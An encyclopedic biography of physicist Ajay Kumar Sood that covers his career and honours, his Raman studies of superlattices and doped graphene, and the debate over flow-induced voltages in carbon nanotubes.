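# Ajay Kumar Sood: Physicist and Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India

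## Education, posts and honours

Ajay Kumar Sood, born in Gwalior on 26 June 1951, is an Indian experimental physicist who has been the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) to the Government of India since April 2022. The PSA, whose office dates from 1999, advises the prime minister and the cabinet on science, technology and innovation. Sood also chairs the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council (PM-STIAC), after four years as an ordinary member. Before his appointment as PSA, he spent nearly half a century in research, most of it at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru (formerly Bangalore).

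His field is condensed matter physics, the physics of solids and liquids. "Hard" condensed matter covers crystals and electronic materials. "Soft" condensed matter covers colloids (fine particles suspended in a liquid, as in paint), gels and other easily deformed materials. Sood has worked on both, though many physicists spend a career on one. *PEOPLE Associates (Former)*, a directory page of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, lists colloids, soap-like molecules and membranes among his soft-matter interests, and layered semiconductors, carbon nanotubes and graphene among his hard-matter interests.

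Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide, and a single-walled tube has one such layer. A phonon is a quantum of vibration of the atoms in a solid, the smallest amount by which the energy of a given vibration can change. Sood usually detects phonons by Raman scattering, in which light changes colour as it gains energy from vibrations or loses energy to them.

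### Education and employment

Sood's own CV, the Indian Institute of Science's *Biodata of Professor A.K. Sood*, is the most detailed account of his career and gives the month for most of his posts. He received his master's degree in physics from Panjab University in Chandigarh in 1972. In August 1973 he became a scientist at what is now the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research in Kalpakkam, and remained on its staff until July 1988.

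Sood earned his doctorate from IISc in 1982 while employed at Kalpakkam, according to the biography in Infosys Prize's *Prof. Ajay K. Sood*. He had been in that job for nine years. His CV lists five papers from before 1983, including a 1979 model, written with S. Dattagupta, of how rotating molecules show up in infrared and Raman measurements, and Raman studies of calcite and potash alum from 1981. He was therefore working with scattered light well before he moved to Bengaluru.

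From May 1983 to May 1985, Sood held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart. His CV shows no break in the Kalpakkam post, so the fellowship was probably a leave of absence. *Prof Ajay K Sood appointed as Principal Scientific Adviser*, the notice the Indian Institute of Science published when he became PSA, calls it a "sojourn". Sood was first author of two papers from the fellowship, both on vibrations in layered semiconductor crystals and published in 1985.

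IISc hired him as an associate professor in July 1988 and made him a full professor in July 1994. He headed its Division of Physical and Mathematical Sciences from December 1998 to March 2008. His regular professorship ended in July 2016, the month after he turned 65, and he stayed on as an honorary professor. He held a "Year of Science" chair at the institute when the government appointed him in 2022, and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Prof. Ajay Kumar Sood* now gives his academic title as National Science Chair Professor. He has also been an honorary professor at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in Bengaluru since 1993. According to his CV, which dates from 2023 or later, 46 students had completed doctorates under his supervision.

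### Academy posts

As his time as division head ended, Sood began to hold offices in scientific academies, which elect their own members and try to speak for science as a whole. The Indian National Science Academy's *The Year Book 2026* (2026) lists him as vice-president from 2008 to 2010 and president from 2017 to 2019. The academy was founded in 1935, and the government recognised it in 1945 as the premier society for all branches of Indian science. Its stated aims include coordinating the work of other academies and government departments, protecting the interests of scientists and presenting Indian research abroad. Satyendra Nath Bose and Homi Bhabha were among its earlier presidents.

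Between those two terms, Sood was president of the Indian Academy of Sciences, a separate body in Bengaluru, from 2010 to 2012. From 2013 to 2018 he was secretary-general of The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), which is based in Trieste and promotes science in the developing world. His last two years in that post overlapped with his presidency in New Delhi.

Sood held a senior academy office in every calendar year from 2008 to 2019. He also sat on an earlier scientific advisory council to the prime minister from 2009 to 2014. By 2022 he had long experience of the committee work through which Indian scientists deal with their government. The offices are good evidence of that experience and of his colleagues' confidence in him, but weaker evidence of what he did in them, since a list of past presidents gives only names and years.

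### The main honours

The date of Sood's Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar Prize, the earliest of his major honours, is disputed. The Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a government research organisation, awards the prize to Indian scientists. Under the rules in CSIR News' *Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar Prize (SSB) for Science & Technology 2020*, candidates may be no older than 45, and the prize is for work done mainly in India over the previous five years.

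Sood and Ganapathy Baskaran won the Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar Prize in physical sciences for 1990, according to CSIR's official list, *Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar Prize For Science And Technology*. The minister for human resource development presented the 1990 and 1991 awards on 13 December 1991. Sood's CV, the Indian Institute of Science's notice of his appointment as Principal Scientific Adviser, and the institute's research profile of him, *Prof Ajay Kumar Sood*, incorrectly date the prize to 1999.

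A second document rules out the later date, 1999. The *Handbook of Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar Prize Winners (1958-1998)*, compiled for CSIR by Mallick, Dewan and Dhawan (1999), covers all 334 winners up to 1998 and lists Sood under 1990. The age limit is also evidence against 1999, since Sood turned 48 that June and his own CV describes the prize as one for scientists under 45. Most likely, one digit was wrong in a CV and other people copied the error.

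CSIR gave him the award for his experiments on charged polystyrene balls suspended in water and his study of phonons in semiconductor superlattices, which are crystals grown in alternating thin layers. Experimenters can adjust how strongly the balls repel one another, and the balls settle into arrangements like those of atoms in a crystal, a liquid or a glass, so they serve as a large, slow model of ordinary matter. The superlattice work began in Stuttgart, so if the rule about work done mainly in India already applied in 1990, the polystyrene experiments met it more clearly.

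Sood received the TWAS Prize in Physics in 2000. His entry in the TWAS directory, *Sood Ajay Kumar*, gives the field and year but no citation, so the prize cannot be tied to a particular result. In 2013 he received the Padma Shri, India's fourth-highest civilian award, from the President of India for his contributions to science and technology.

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, elected Sood a Fellow in 2015. IISc's notice attributes his election to his research on nanosystems and soft matter, and the Royal Society's *Professor Ajay Sood FRS* describes his interests in the same terms. He then served on the society's committee for astronomy and physics for three years.

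Sood's two most recent elections both came while he was PSA, but they honour different kinds of work. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him an International Honorary Member in 2025. The Academy's *Ajay Kumar Sood* lists him under "Leadership, Policy, and Communications" and gives his specialty as public affairs and public policy. This election therefore honours his work as an adviser rather than adding to the recognition of his physics.

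The Australian Academy of Science elected him a corresponding member in 2026 for his physics alone. Its statement, *Ajay Sood*, is the most specific of all the tributes. It covers phonons in superlattices, Raman studies of graphene devices, electricity from liquid flowing over carbon nanotubes, heat engines driven by bacteria, chaotic flow in soft materials and flocking among shaken grains. It is also the most generous, crediting Sood with having "initiated several contemporary research areas". Testing this claim of priority means comparing his papers with what other groups had published by then. An academy writes such a statement to explain a choice it has already made, so it has no reason to include doubts.

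### Biographies and shared credit

Different groups of specialists in several countries have honoured Sood's work over more than three decades. Their decisions were not entirely independent, because earlier prizes tend to help with later ones, but the whole sequence would be hard to explain without a substantial body of research.

The official biographies share so much text that they add less than their number suggests. The American Academy's entry is almost word for word the biography from the PSA's office, and the TWAS entry shares much of the same text. TWAS also hosts a copy of the CV, *Biodata of Professor A.K. Sood*, with the same posts and months. When several of these pages agree on a date, they may all be repeating one source, and the Bhatnagar error shows how widely a mistake can spread. It is safer to consult whoever gave the award or made the appointment.

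The sources still differ slightly. For example, TWAS dates Sood's election as a fellow to 2001, while his CV gives 2002. Both dates may be correct if TWAS fellowships begin the year after election, as they did for the fellows the Indian National Science Academy elected in 2025, whose fellowships began on 1 January 2026.

Biographies also tend to attach a single name to a result. *A.K. Sood*, a speaker's biography from the University of Electro-Communications dated about 2010, describes the voltage produced when gas flows over semiconductors and nanotubes as "popularly known as Sood Effect", and adds that a US company had licensed the patent. Sood and Shankar Ghosh wrote the 2004 paper that reported the effect, and both are named on the patent. A licence is evidence that somebody saw commercial promise in the idea, but not that the physical explanation is right or that a useful device resulted.

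Publication counts have a similar weakness, because every co-author of a paper can count it in full. The 2010 biography gives a total of more than 268 papers. IISc's research profile now lists 524 journal articles, about 25,000 citations and an h-index of 65, meaning 65 of the publications have at least 65 citations each. These figures still reflect a large and widely read body of work.

The CV is a better guide to how the work was done. It lists a selection of 52 papers, all with co-authors. Sood is the first author of three, the two from Stuttgart in 1985 and the one on gas flow in 2004, and the last author of more than half. In experimental physics the first author usually did most of the hands-on work, while the last is often the head of the laboratory, who chose the problem, found the money and supervised the measurements. The convention is loose and doesn't establish who had a particular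 idea. Still, the pattern fits a scientist who did much of his own early work at the bench and later ran a group.

Some of the people in that group appear on the Indian Institute of Science's list of his former doctoral students, which gives their thesis titles and any second supervisors. N. Chandrabhas, for instance, completed a thesis in 1995 on fullerenes (closed cages of carbon atoms) under high pressure, and is the first author of a 1994 paper on the same subject in Sood's selection. Sood used the plural when the Royal Society elected him, telling the Deccan Herald that he was happy "to be recognised for our work". The 2008 paper on graphene, among the best known in the selection, has eleven authors, with Anindya Das first and Sood last.

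## Raman experiments on layered crystals and graphene

Sood began studying solids with scattered light at Kalpakkam, and he was still co-authoring papers of this kind two years after he became PSA. Over those decades, he used the same basic measurement on very different materials.

### How Raman scattering works

The experimenter shines a laser on the sample, because every photon in a laser beam has almost exactly the same energy. A photon enters the solid and excites an electron, which leaves behind a positively charged vacancy, or hole. The excited electron can give some of its energy to the atoms as a vibration, called a phonon. The electron then drops back into the hole, and the solid emits a new photon. This photon has less energy than the first, and the difference is the energy of the phonon. If the atoms are already vibrating, the electron can absorb a phonon instead, and the outgoing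 photon then has more energy than the first.

A spectrometer spreads the outgoing light by colour, and the vibrations appear as lines shifted from the colour of the laser. Physicists measure the shift as the change in the number of wavelengths that fit into a centimetre, in units of inverse centimetres (cm⁻¹). One of graphene's main lines is shifted by about 1,584 cm⁻¹, so with a green laser of 514.5 nanometres it appears at about 560 nanometres, a yellower green.

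The position of a line gives the energy of the phonon, which rises when the bonds between atoms become stiffer. The width shows how long the phonon lasts, since a shorter-lived vibration has a less definite energy and so produces a broader line. The area under the line measures how likely the scattering is, which depends on the electrons as well as the atoms. Scattering becomes much stronger at resonance, for example when the energy of the laser photons matches the energy of a jump that electrons in the material can make.

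Visible light has a wavelength much longer than the spacing between atoms, so Raman scattering that creates a single phonon in a perfect crystal can detect only vibrations in which neighbouring cells of the crystal move almost in step. Physicists usually study shorter waves by scattering neutrons from the crystal, but thin layers offer another way.

### Confined vibrations in superlattices

As a postdoctoral fellow in Stuttgart, Sood worked with José Menéndez, Manuel Cardona and Klaus Ploog on superlattices of gallium arsenide and aluminium arsenide. The layers in their three samples were 2 or 6 nanometres thick.

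Gallium atoms are more than twice as heavy as aluminium atoms, so the gallium and arsenic atoms in one layer vibrate against each other at frequencies that the neighbouring aluminium arsenide cannot sustain, and the vibration dies out at the boundary. In a later review, *Phonons in Semiconductor Superlattices*, Sood (1989) put the penetration depth at about one atomic layer, or 2.83 ångströms. The aluminium arsenide vibrations reach only about a third as far into the gallium arsenide. Sound-like vibrations travel through the whole stack because both materials can carry them at the same frequencies.

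A trapped vibration forms a standing wave, like the wave on a guitar string. The wave numbered m has m half-wavelengths across the layer, so its wave vector (2π divided by the wavelength) is

q = mπ / ((n + 1)a)

where n is the number of atomic layers and a is the thickness of each. A 20-ångström layer of gallium arsenide has about seven atomic layers, so half a wavelength of its lowest mode is about 23 ångströms, slightly more than the layer itself. The extra 1 in the formula is a later correction. The arsenic atoms at the boundary still move a little, and the first atom that stays still is an aluminium atom on the far side.

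The first Stuttgart paper, *Resonance Raman scattering by confined LO and TO phonons in GaAs-AlAs superlattices* (Sood, Menéndez and colleagues, 1985), compared spectra taken at resonance and away from it. Its main result was that the odd-numbered waves gave the stronger lines away from resonance, but the even-numbered ones dominated near it. A vibration can affect electrons by distorting the bonds, which shifts the electrons' energy levels, and, in a crystal of partly charged atoms, by creating an electric field. The field effect is stronger at resonance, and its symmetry favours the even-numbered waves. The paper also reported confined waves in which the atoms move sideways, along the layers. Those should be invisible when light enters and leaves at right angles to the layers, and Sood's review suggests that defects in the crystal made them visible.

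A companion paper, *Interface vibrational modes in GaAs-AlAs superlattices* (Sood, Menéndez and colleagues, 1985), reported Raman lines from vibrations that are strongest at the interface and fade into the layers on both sides. A fairly simple model accounted for the lines by treating each layer as a continuous material with its own electrical response. Sood's review describes this as the first observation of such modes by Raman scattering. A third paper, *Second-order Raman scattering by confined optical phonons and interface vibrational modes* (Sood, Menéndez and colleagues, 1985), extended the work to events in which the light creates two phonons at once.

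The standing waves also give a way around the blind spot, because each has a known wave vector and a measurable frequency. Together they show how frequency depends on wavelength in ordinary gallium arsenide. The Stuttgart results agreed well with the neutron data for the longer waves but not for the shorter ones. Later work with smoother samples attributed most of the discrepancy to rough interfaces. If a layer is one atom thicker in some places than in others, q changes by an amount proportional to m, so the effect is largest for the high-numbered waves. This effect also makes Raman spectra useful for checking how well a superlattice has been grown.

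Later calculations support the basic picture of confinement. *First-principles calculations of vibrational spectra of CdSe/CdS superlattices* (2021), which studied a different pair of semiconductors, found that every optical vibration in its model stayed in one material. The frequencies varied by no more than 0.01 cm⁻¹ with wave vector along the stacking direction, as expected if the waves cannot travel from layer to layer.

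Sood is the first author of all three 1985 papers, but Cardona co-wrote most of the papers Sood published in 1984 and 1985, according to the Indian Institute of Science CV. These papers cover silicon and germanium as well as superlattices. The CV also lists a 1986 reply by the four authors on "superlattice effects", so other physicists evidently questioned part of the analysis within a year.

### The graphene transistor

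Two decades later, Sood's group in Bengaluru used Raman scattering to study electrons rather than layers. Doping means adding electrons to a material or removing them, which leaves holes. Graphene is easy to dope because every atom is on the surface. In the usual device, the graphene lies on about 300 nanometres of silicon dioxide, with silicon underneath as a "back gate". A voltage on the silicon draws charge into the graphene, but the oxide is so thick that even a large voltage draws in relatively little. Doping in earlier Raman studies had stayed below 10¹³ carriers per square centimetre.

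Das, Pisana and colleagues reached about 5 × 10¹³ charge carriers per square centimetre in *Electrochemically Top Gated Graphene* (2007), a preprint that appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology* the next year. They peeled graphene from graphite, attached two gold electrodes, and covered it with a thin layer of polymer containing lithium perchlorate, a salt. A platinum electrode in the polymer served as the gate. When its voltage is positive, lithium ions form a layer a few nanometres thick at the graphene, and electrons collect in the graphene opposite them. A negative voltage brings perchlorate ions instead and produces holes. The ions and the graphene form a capacitor, which stores charge on two facing surfaces. Because the gap between them is so narrow, it holds roughly 180 times as much charge per volt as the back gate.

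Part of the gate voltage drives charge across this capacitor. The rest raises the energy of the electrons in the graphene, which has few free states near its neutral point (the voltage at which it has no excess of electrons or holes), so that newcomers have to go into higher ones. In a back-gated device this second part is negligible. Here it matters, and the paper gives the total as

V = 1.16 × 10⁻⁷ √n + 0.723 × 10⁻¹³ n

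where V is the voltage measured from the neutral point and n is the number of carriers per square centimetre. For n = 10¹³, the first term is 0.37 volts and the second is 0.72, which makes about 1.1 volts. The back gate adds 7.2 × 10¹⁰ carriers per volt, so it would need about 139 volts to do the same. At 5 × 10¹³ the figures are about 4.4 volts and nearly 700. (The first coefficient corresponds to an electron speed of 1.0 million metres per second, while the text of the paper gives 1.1 million. The difference is only 0.04 volts at 10¹³.)

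Das and colleagues held each gate voltage for ten minutes to let the current settle, and recorded spectra with a weak green laser. They tracked two lines in the spectra. The G line, near 1,584 cm⁻¹, comes from a single phonon in which neighbouring carbon atoms move against each other. The 2D line, near 2,700 cm⁻¹, comes from a pair of phonons with opposite momentum. It is called 2D because it is the overtone of a line called D, not because of two dimensions.

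The G line was lowest at the neutral point, at 1,583.1 cm⁻¹. It rose by up to 30 cm⁻¹ with hole doping and 25 cm⁻¹ with electron doping, compared with less than 10 cm⁻¹ in earlier experiments, and it narrowed with both types of doping. The 2D line rose by about 20 cm⁻¹ with hole doping. It hardly moved with electron doping until about 3.2 × 10¹³ carriers, then fell by about 20 cm⁻¹. A Raman spectrum can therefore show how much charge a heavily doped sample has and whether the carriers are electrons or holes.

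The height of the 2D line relative to the G line also changed strongly with doping. Some researchers had been using this ratio, or the position of the G line, to count the layers in a flake. Das and colleagues warned against both methods, since a change in doping can look like a change in thickness. The shape of the 2D line is a more reliable indicator of the number of layers.

### Why the G line stiffens and narrows

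The G line narrows because doping blocks one way for the G phonon to decay. Graphene has no energy gap between its filled and empty electron states, so a G phonon, with an energy of about 196 millielectronvolts (meV), can decay by lifting an electron from a filled state to an empty one. This shortens the phonon's life and broadens the line. Doping with electrons fills the states that the lifted electron would have entered, and two electrons cannot occupy the same state, so the phonon lasts longer and the line is narrower. Doping with holes has the same effect because it empties the states from which the electron would have started.

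The blocking is complete once doping has shifted the Fermi level, the top of the filled states, by half the phonon energy, or 98 meV. With the electron speed given in the paper, this takes only about 6 × 10¹¹ carriers per square centimetre, although heat and uneven charge make the change more gradual. Most of the narrowing therefore occurs well below the highest doping levels, while the line's frequency continues to rise with further doping.

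Adding either electrons or holes raises the frequency of the G line, even though extra electrons expand the crystal slightly, which should weaken the bonds and lower the frequency. Holes should do the reverse. In undoped graphene, the G vibration constantly disturbs the electrons, and their response reduces the force that pulls the atoms back, which lowers the frequency. This softening is called a Kohn anomaly. Doping blocks many of the electron jumps involved, so the frequency goes back up. The usual theory of vibrations does not predict the effect because it assumes that electrons adjust instantly to every movement of the atoms. A G vibration takes only about 21 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), which is too short for the electrons to adjust fully.

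The phonons behind the 2D line are too far from the anomaly for it to affect them much. The line shifts mainly because the lattice expands or contracts, so holes raise its frequency and large numbers of electrons lower it.

### How well the result has held up

Das and colleagues calculated the number of carriers at each polymer-gate voltage rather than measuring it directly. The formula they used assumes that the charged layer is 2 nanometres thick, but published values ranged from about 1 to 5 nanometres, and nobody could settle the matter by measuring the concentration of free ions in the polymer. Across that range, the formula gives a voltage of about 0.7 to 2.2 volts for 10¹³ carriers. The shifts in the spectrum are therefore much more certain than the doping levels assigned to them. Theory reproduced the general behaviour of the G line but fitted it poorly at high doping, and Das and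 colleagues wrote that the calculations needed another look. Some of the mismatch could come from errors in the doping scale.

Froehlicher and Berciaud (2015), in *Raman Spectroscopy of Electrochemically-Gated Graphene Transistors*, measured the polymer gate's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), which Das and colleagues had based on an assumption. Froehlicher and Berciaud built devices with both a polymer gate and a back gate, whose capacitance follows from the thickness of the oxide. At each of a series of back-gate voltages, they swept the polymer gate until the G line was at its broadest, which marks the neutral point. The more charge the back gate supplied, the more the polymer gate had to cancel. The ratio between the two voltages gave the polymer gate a capacitance of 3.3 microfarads per square centimetre, compared with the 2.2 that follows from the 2-nanometre assumption.

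Reaching 10¹³ carriers would take about 0.85 volts instead of 1.1 if the gate capacitance were 3.3. The earlier estimate was therefore reasonable but probably not exact, and the new figure cannot simply replace it because gates differ so much. Five of Froehlicher and Berciaud's devices had an average capacitance of 4.5, with a spread of 1.5, and they found that a gate left in air could lose up to 90% of its capacitance in a couple of days.

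With the gate calibrated, the theory of the G line fitted both its position and its width very well. This result, from a separate laboratory in Strasbourg, strongly supports the explanation that Das and colleagues had adopted. The support is weaker for the most heavily doped samples, because Froehlicher and Berciaud's simple rule for converting the line's position into a Fermi level works only up to about 500 or 600 meV, and 5 × 10¹³ carriers per square centimetre corresponds to roughly 900 meV.

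The usual measurements of the G and 2D lines also have a lower limit of about 10¹² carriers per square centimetre, according to *Ultra-low doping and local charge variation in graphene measured by Raman* (Chen, Ullberg and colleagues, 2020). In very clean graphene, the 2D line splits into two overlapping peaks, which move further apart as the charge density falls. Chen and colleagues used this separation to measure densities down to about 10¹⁰ carriers per square centimetre.

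### Credit for the graphene work

The experiment combined ideas from several groups. Other researchers had already used the polymer gate on carbon nanotubes. Two papers published earlier in 2007 had shown the G line rising and narrowing in back-gated graphene, an effect theorists had predicted in 2006. Simone Pisana of Cambridge, the first author of one of those papers, was the second author of this one. Das and colleagues added a much wider range of doping, the contrasting behaviour of the 2D line, and a practical way to read charge from a spectrum.

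Five of the eleven authors, including Anindya Das and Sood, were at IISc. Pisana, Stefano Piscanec and Andrea Ferrari were at Cambridge, and Umesh Waghmare was at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre in Bengaluru. One of the two Manchester authors was Andre Geim, who co-wrote the 2004 paper that introduced graphene to most physicists. Only Ferrari and Sood gave contact addresses, which usually means joint responsibility for a paper. Sood has a good claim to a leading part in this work, but the Australian academy's statement that he "initiated" research areas is too strong for it, because the area was already moving quickly when the paper appeared.

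### Later materials

Sood's group later used gated Raman measurements on other thin crystals. His CV lists studies of phosphorene (a single layer of black phosphorus) in 2016, molybdenum ditelluride in 2020 and rhenium disulphide in 2021. Biswanath Chakraborty, first author of the phosphorene paper, had worked on the graphene transistor. Unlike graphene, these materials are semiconductors. Where the energy gap is larger than a phonon's energy, the phonon cannot decay by exciting an electron across the gap, so the explanation for the line narrowing in graphene does not apply. The rhenium disulphide paper examines a Fano resonance, an asymmetric spectral line that is another sign of coupling between electrons and vibrations.

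Sood's CV also lists several papers on molybdenum disulphide, another layered semiconductor. In 2015, he and three co-authors used pulses of light and terahertz radiation to follow its charge carriers, and in 2020 he and thirteen co-authors published a paper on how metal contacts affect a single layer. Other entries on the material describe a foam and a strain sensor.

His most recent Raman papers, two of them from 2024, return to bulk crystals. *Pressure-dependent excitonic instability and structural phase transition* (2024) found that pressure could not turn a compound of tantalum, nickel and sulphur into an excitonic insulator, a state in which electrons and holes pair up throughout the crystal. The crystal did change structure between 4.2 and 6 gigapascals (about 42,000 to 60,000 times atmospheric pressure), and it probably began to turn into a metal at 10.8 gigapascals.

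The other paper, Mohanty, Telang and colleagues' *Magnon excitation and spin-phonon coupling in A2Ir2O7 (A=Gd, Dy, and Er)* (2024), reports Raman signs of magnons, quanta of magnetic waves, in three iridium oxides. Two atomic vibrations stiffened in the magnetic state and another broadened unexpectedly, so the atoms' motion evidently depends on their magnetic order. Sood is the last author on the tantalum paper, but the author list doesn't show how much time he still spent on research while in government.

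## Experiments on matter driven by flow, shaking and bacteria

Sood used Raman scattering mainly on materials at rest, but his group in Bengaluru also studied matter that an outside force keeps moving. In 2003, the group made news around the world with an experiment on flow-induced voltage, which appears along a solid when a liquid or gas flows over it.

### Voltage from a flowing liquid

In 2001 the theorists Petr Král and Moshe Shapiro predicted that a liquid flowing past a carbon nanotube would drive a current in it. The liquid rubs against the tube and creates phonons that travel mostly downstream, and this "phonon wind" sweeps electrons along. They also suggested, without working out the details, that the electric fields of ions in the liquid could drag the electrons directly.

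Shankar Ghosh, Sood and N. Kumar, a theorist at the Raman Research Institute in Bengaluru, reported a voltage of this kind in *Carbon Nanotube Flow Sensors*, published in *Science* in February 2003. They mounted a bundle of single-walled nanotubes between metal electrodes inside a glass tube and passed liquids over it. The bundle was the size of a sesame seed and held about 50 trillion nanotubes, according to Science News' *Streams plus nanostrands equals electricity* (2003). The voltage rose with flow speed and reached about 10 millivolts. Hydrochloric acid, which is full of ions, gave about five times the voltage of water and nearly 60 times that of methanol.

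The group also tested other forms of carbon at the same size and flow speeds. Graphite gave no measurable signal, and multi-walled nanotubes gave one about ten times weaker. Moumita Das, Ramaswamy, Sood and colleagues recalled these results in *Flow-induced currents in nanotubes* (2005) and concluded that the effect depends on confining the electrons to one dimension.

The strangest feature was how slowly the voltage grew. Persson, Tartaglino and colleagues (2004), in *Electronic friction and liquid-flow-induced voltage in nanotubes*, gave the fit to the 2003 data for water as

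U = 0.26 mV × ln(v / v₀)

where v is the flow speed and v₀ is 1.54 × 10⁻⁷ metres per second. Each tenfold rise in speed therefore adds the same 0.6 millivolts. A linear law would multiply the voltage by ten each time, and the two soon part company:

| Flow speed | Voltage from the fit | Linear law with the same start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre per second | 0.49 mV | 0.49 mV |
| 10 micrometres per second | 1.1 mV | 4.9 mV |
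| 100 micrometres per second | 1.7 mV | 49 mV |
| 1 millimetre per second | 2.3 mV | 490 mV |
| 1 centimetre per second | 2.9 mV | 4,900 mV |

The logarithmic response lets a flow sensor detect extremely slow flows, but an error of only 0.06 millivolts changes the inferred speed by about a quarter. The response is also hard to explain, because most simple mechanisms give a linear one. Persson and colleagues put the range at nearly six decades (factors of ten) of speed. The group's own next paper put it at five, which better matches the lowest and highest speeds that Persson and colleagues quote.

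### The dispute over the cause

Ghosh, Sood and Kumar first explained the voltage as a ratchet effect. They proposed that ions near a nanotube create an asymmetric electric potential, which keeps changing as the liquid flows past. Charges hopping at random cross the peaks in this potential more easily in one direction than in the other, so on average they drift that way.

A. E. Cohen published a comment in *Science* later in 2003, and the three replied in the same issue. Cohen attributed the voltage to a streaming potential, which Hermann von Helmholtz had described in 1879. Ions of one sign gather beside a charged surface, the moving liquid carries them downstream, and the separated charge produces a voltage. If Cohen was right, the electrons in the nanotubes had no special part in producing the voltage.

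Persson and colleagues thought that neither the streaming potential nor the phonon wind could explain the voltage, since both make it proportional to speed when the flow is slow. They were also unconvinced by the ratchets, "for which there seems to be no independent evidence". They proposed instead that the water next to a nanotube forms a solid-like layer, pinned by ions stuck to the tube's surface. The flow stretches this layer until it slips, then stretches it again. Heat helps the layer over each barrier to slipping, as in friction between solids, so the force grows with the logarithm of the speed. The force makes the ions creep along the tube, and they pull electrons with them.

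Their theory led to testable predictions that the voltage would depend strongly on temperature, that ions would build up downstream, and that the signal would contain a characteristic stick-slip noise. Persson and colleagues thanked Sood and Kumar for unpublished information, so the disagreement was evidently friendly.

In *Flow-induced voltage and current generation in carbon nanotubes* (2004), Ghosh, Sood and colleagues answered with new measurements and a new theory. They measured the current as well as the voltage, and both grew almost logarithmically. The ratio of voltage to current was 70 ohms, the resistance of the nanotube sample, while the liquid's resistance was about 100,000 ohms. They concluded that this ruled out a streaming potential "quite decisively".

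The argument is weaker than that, because a streaming potential would also have given about 70 ohms. The nanotubes and the liquid connect the same two electrodes, and in any ordinary circuit the open-circuit voltage divided by the short-circuit current equals the resistance between the terminals, wherever the source is.

Their second test has a similar problem. They applied a bias voltage between the nanotubes and a gold electrode in a potassium chloride solution, and the signal changed sign when they reversed the bias. Ghosh and colleagues explained that a positive bias attracts negative ions, which hold the tubes' holes in place and leave electrons free to drift, while a negative bias frees the holes. But reversing the bias also changes which ions gather beside the tubes, and that could reverse a streaming potential too. The best evidence against Cohen's explanation is therefore still the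 shape of the curve. (The voltages in this paper were also well over a hundred times smaller than in the 2003 fit, a difference it does not discuss.)

They also objected to Král and Shapiro's proposal. They estimated that the phonon wind would need water to move at 1 centimetre per second through gaps 20 nanometres wide, which would take about ten million atmospheres of pressure. The standard formula for viscous flow between plates gives about 3,000 atmospheres for a gap a millimetre long, still far more than a gentle flow can supply.

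The new theory kept Král and Shapiro's second idea, direct drag by ions. Ions in a liquid are always bunching together and spreading out at random, and each bunch pulls on the charges in the nanotube. When the liquid moves, the bunches move with it and drag the charges along, while friction inside the nanotube holds them back. The balance gives

u_D = u_L / (1 + τ_L / τ_D)

where u_L is the speed of the liquid and u_D that of the charges. The time τ_D is how long the nanotube takes to stop a drifting charge, and τ_L is how long the liquid would take to bring one up to its own speed. This looks like a linear law, but τ_L itself depends on speed. In a fast flow each bunch passes too quickly to pull for long, so the liquid loses its grip and the voltage levels off.

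The theory gives a curve that flattens, but not specifically a logarithmic one. Ghosh and colleagues expected a more detailed description of the ions to account for the logarithm. They had also assumed that all the ions move at one speed, although a liquid is slowest beside a surface. Das, Ramaswamy and colleagues removed that assumption in a simulation with 100 ions. The drift of the charges rose with the flow, levelled off and then fell, and it was stronger in narrower channels. This supports the idea of lost grip, though a simplified two-dimensional model cannot show that the same thing happened in the real sample. A later and more fundamental objection, from *Van der Waals Frictional Drag induced by Liquid Flow in Low-Dimensional Systems* (2008), is that the electrostatic friction in the group's theory vanishes for an electrically neutral system such as a nanotube.

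### Later tests

Graphene gave physicists a simpler surface on which to test these ideas. In 2011 another group reported about 20 millivolts from a tiny piece of graphene in flowing hydrochloric acid. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Harvesting Energy from Water Flow over Graphene?*, used much larger pieces in the same solution and found no measurable voltage once they isolated the electrodes from the liquid. The earlier voltage probably came from chemistry at the metal electrodes. The 2003 experiment also had metal electrodes in the flow, so they may have produced its voltage too, but graphite gave no signal, which suggests that the electrodes were not the whole cause.

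Streaming potentials do occur in some devices. Newaz, Markov and colleagues (2012), in *Graphene Transistor as a Probe for Streaming Potential*, found that flow shifted the voltage at which their graphene became neutral, and attributed this to a change in the electrical potential of the nearby liquid. Son, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Suspended single-walled carbon nanotube fluidic sensors*, ruled out the same explanation for their nanotubes because the signal kept its sign when the flow reversed. They thought the flow was reducing the concentration of positive ions near the tubes. Both groups measured how flow changes a transistor's behaviour, which is not quite what Ghosh and Sood had measured.

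The closest match to the Bengaluru result comes from a Warsaw experiment that Kaźmierczak, Binder and colleagues reported in *Direction-sensitive graphene flow sensor* (2023). They held graphene in a glass vessel of liquid on a turntable, so that they could reverse the flow by reversing the rotation. Electrochemical signals in such experiments can be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the signal of interest, so they also recorded the current through the liquid, scaled it to match the graphene signal, and subtracted it. The remaining signal changed sign with the direction of flow and grew roughly logarithmically, which they took as evidence of drag by ions. This is useful support but not proof, because the remaining signal is small and depends on how well the two recordings match. Without an applied voltage, most of their measurements showed only noise.

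Other careful experiments have found a current proportional to the liquid's speed. In one, reported in *Strong electronic winds blowing under liquid flows on carbon surfaces*, Lizée, Marcotte and colleagues (2022) dragged a droplet about a micrometre wide over thin graphite. Silicone oil, which has no ions, worked about as well as a liquid made entirely of ions, and wrinkles in the carbon made the current much larger. Both findings favour Král and Shapiro's phonon wind, since friction is greater on a rougher surface. But these liquids were at least a hundred times as viscous as water, and the current was small or absent unless a voltage was already driving charge through the sample. In the 2003 experiment, ions had mattered a great deal, so the two experiments may well have detected different mechanisms.

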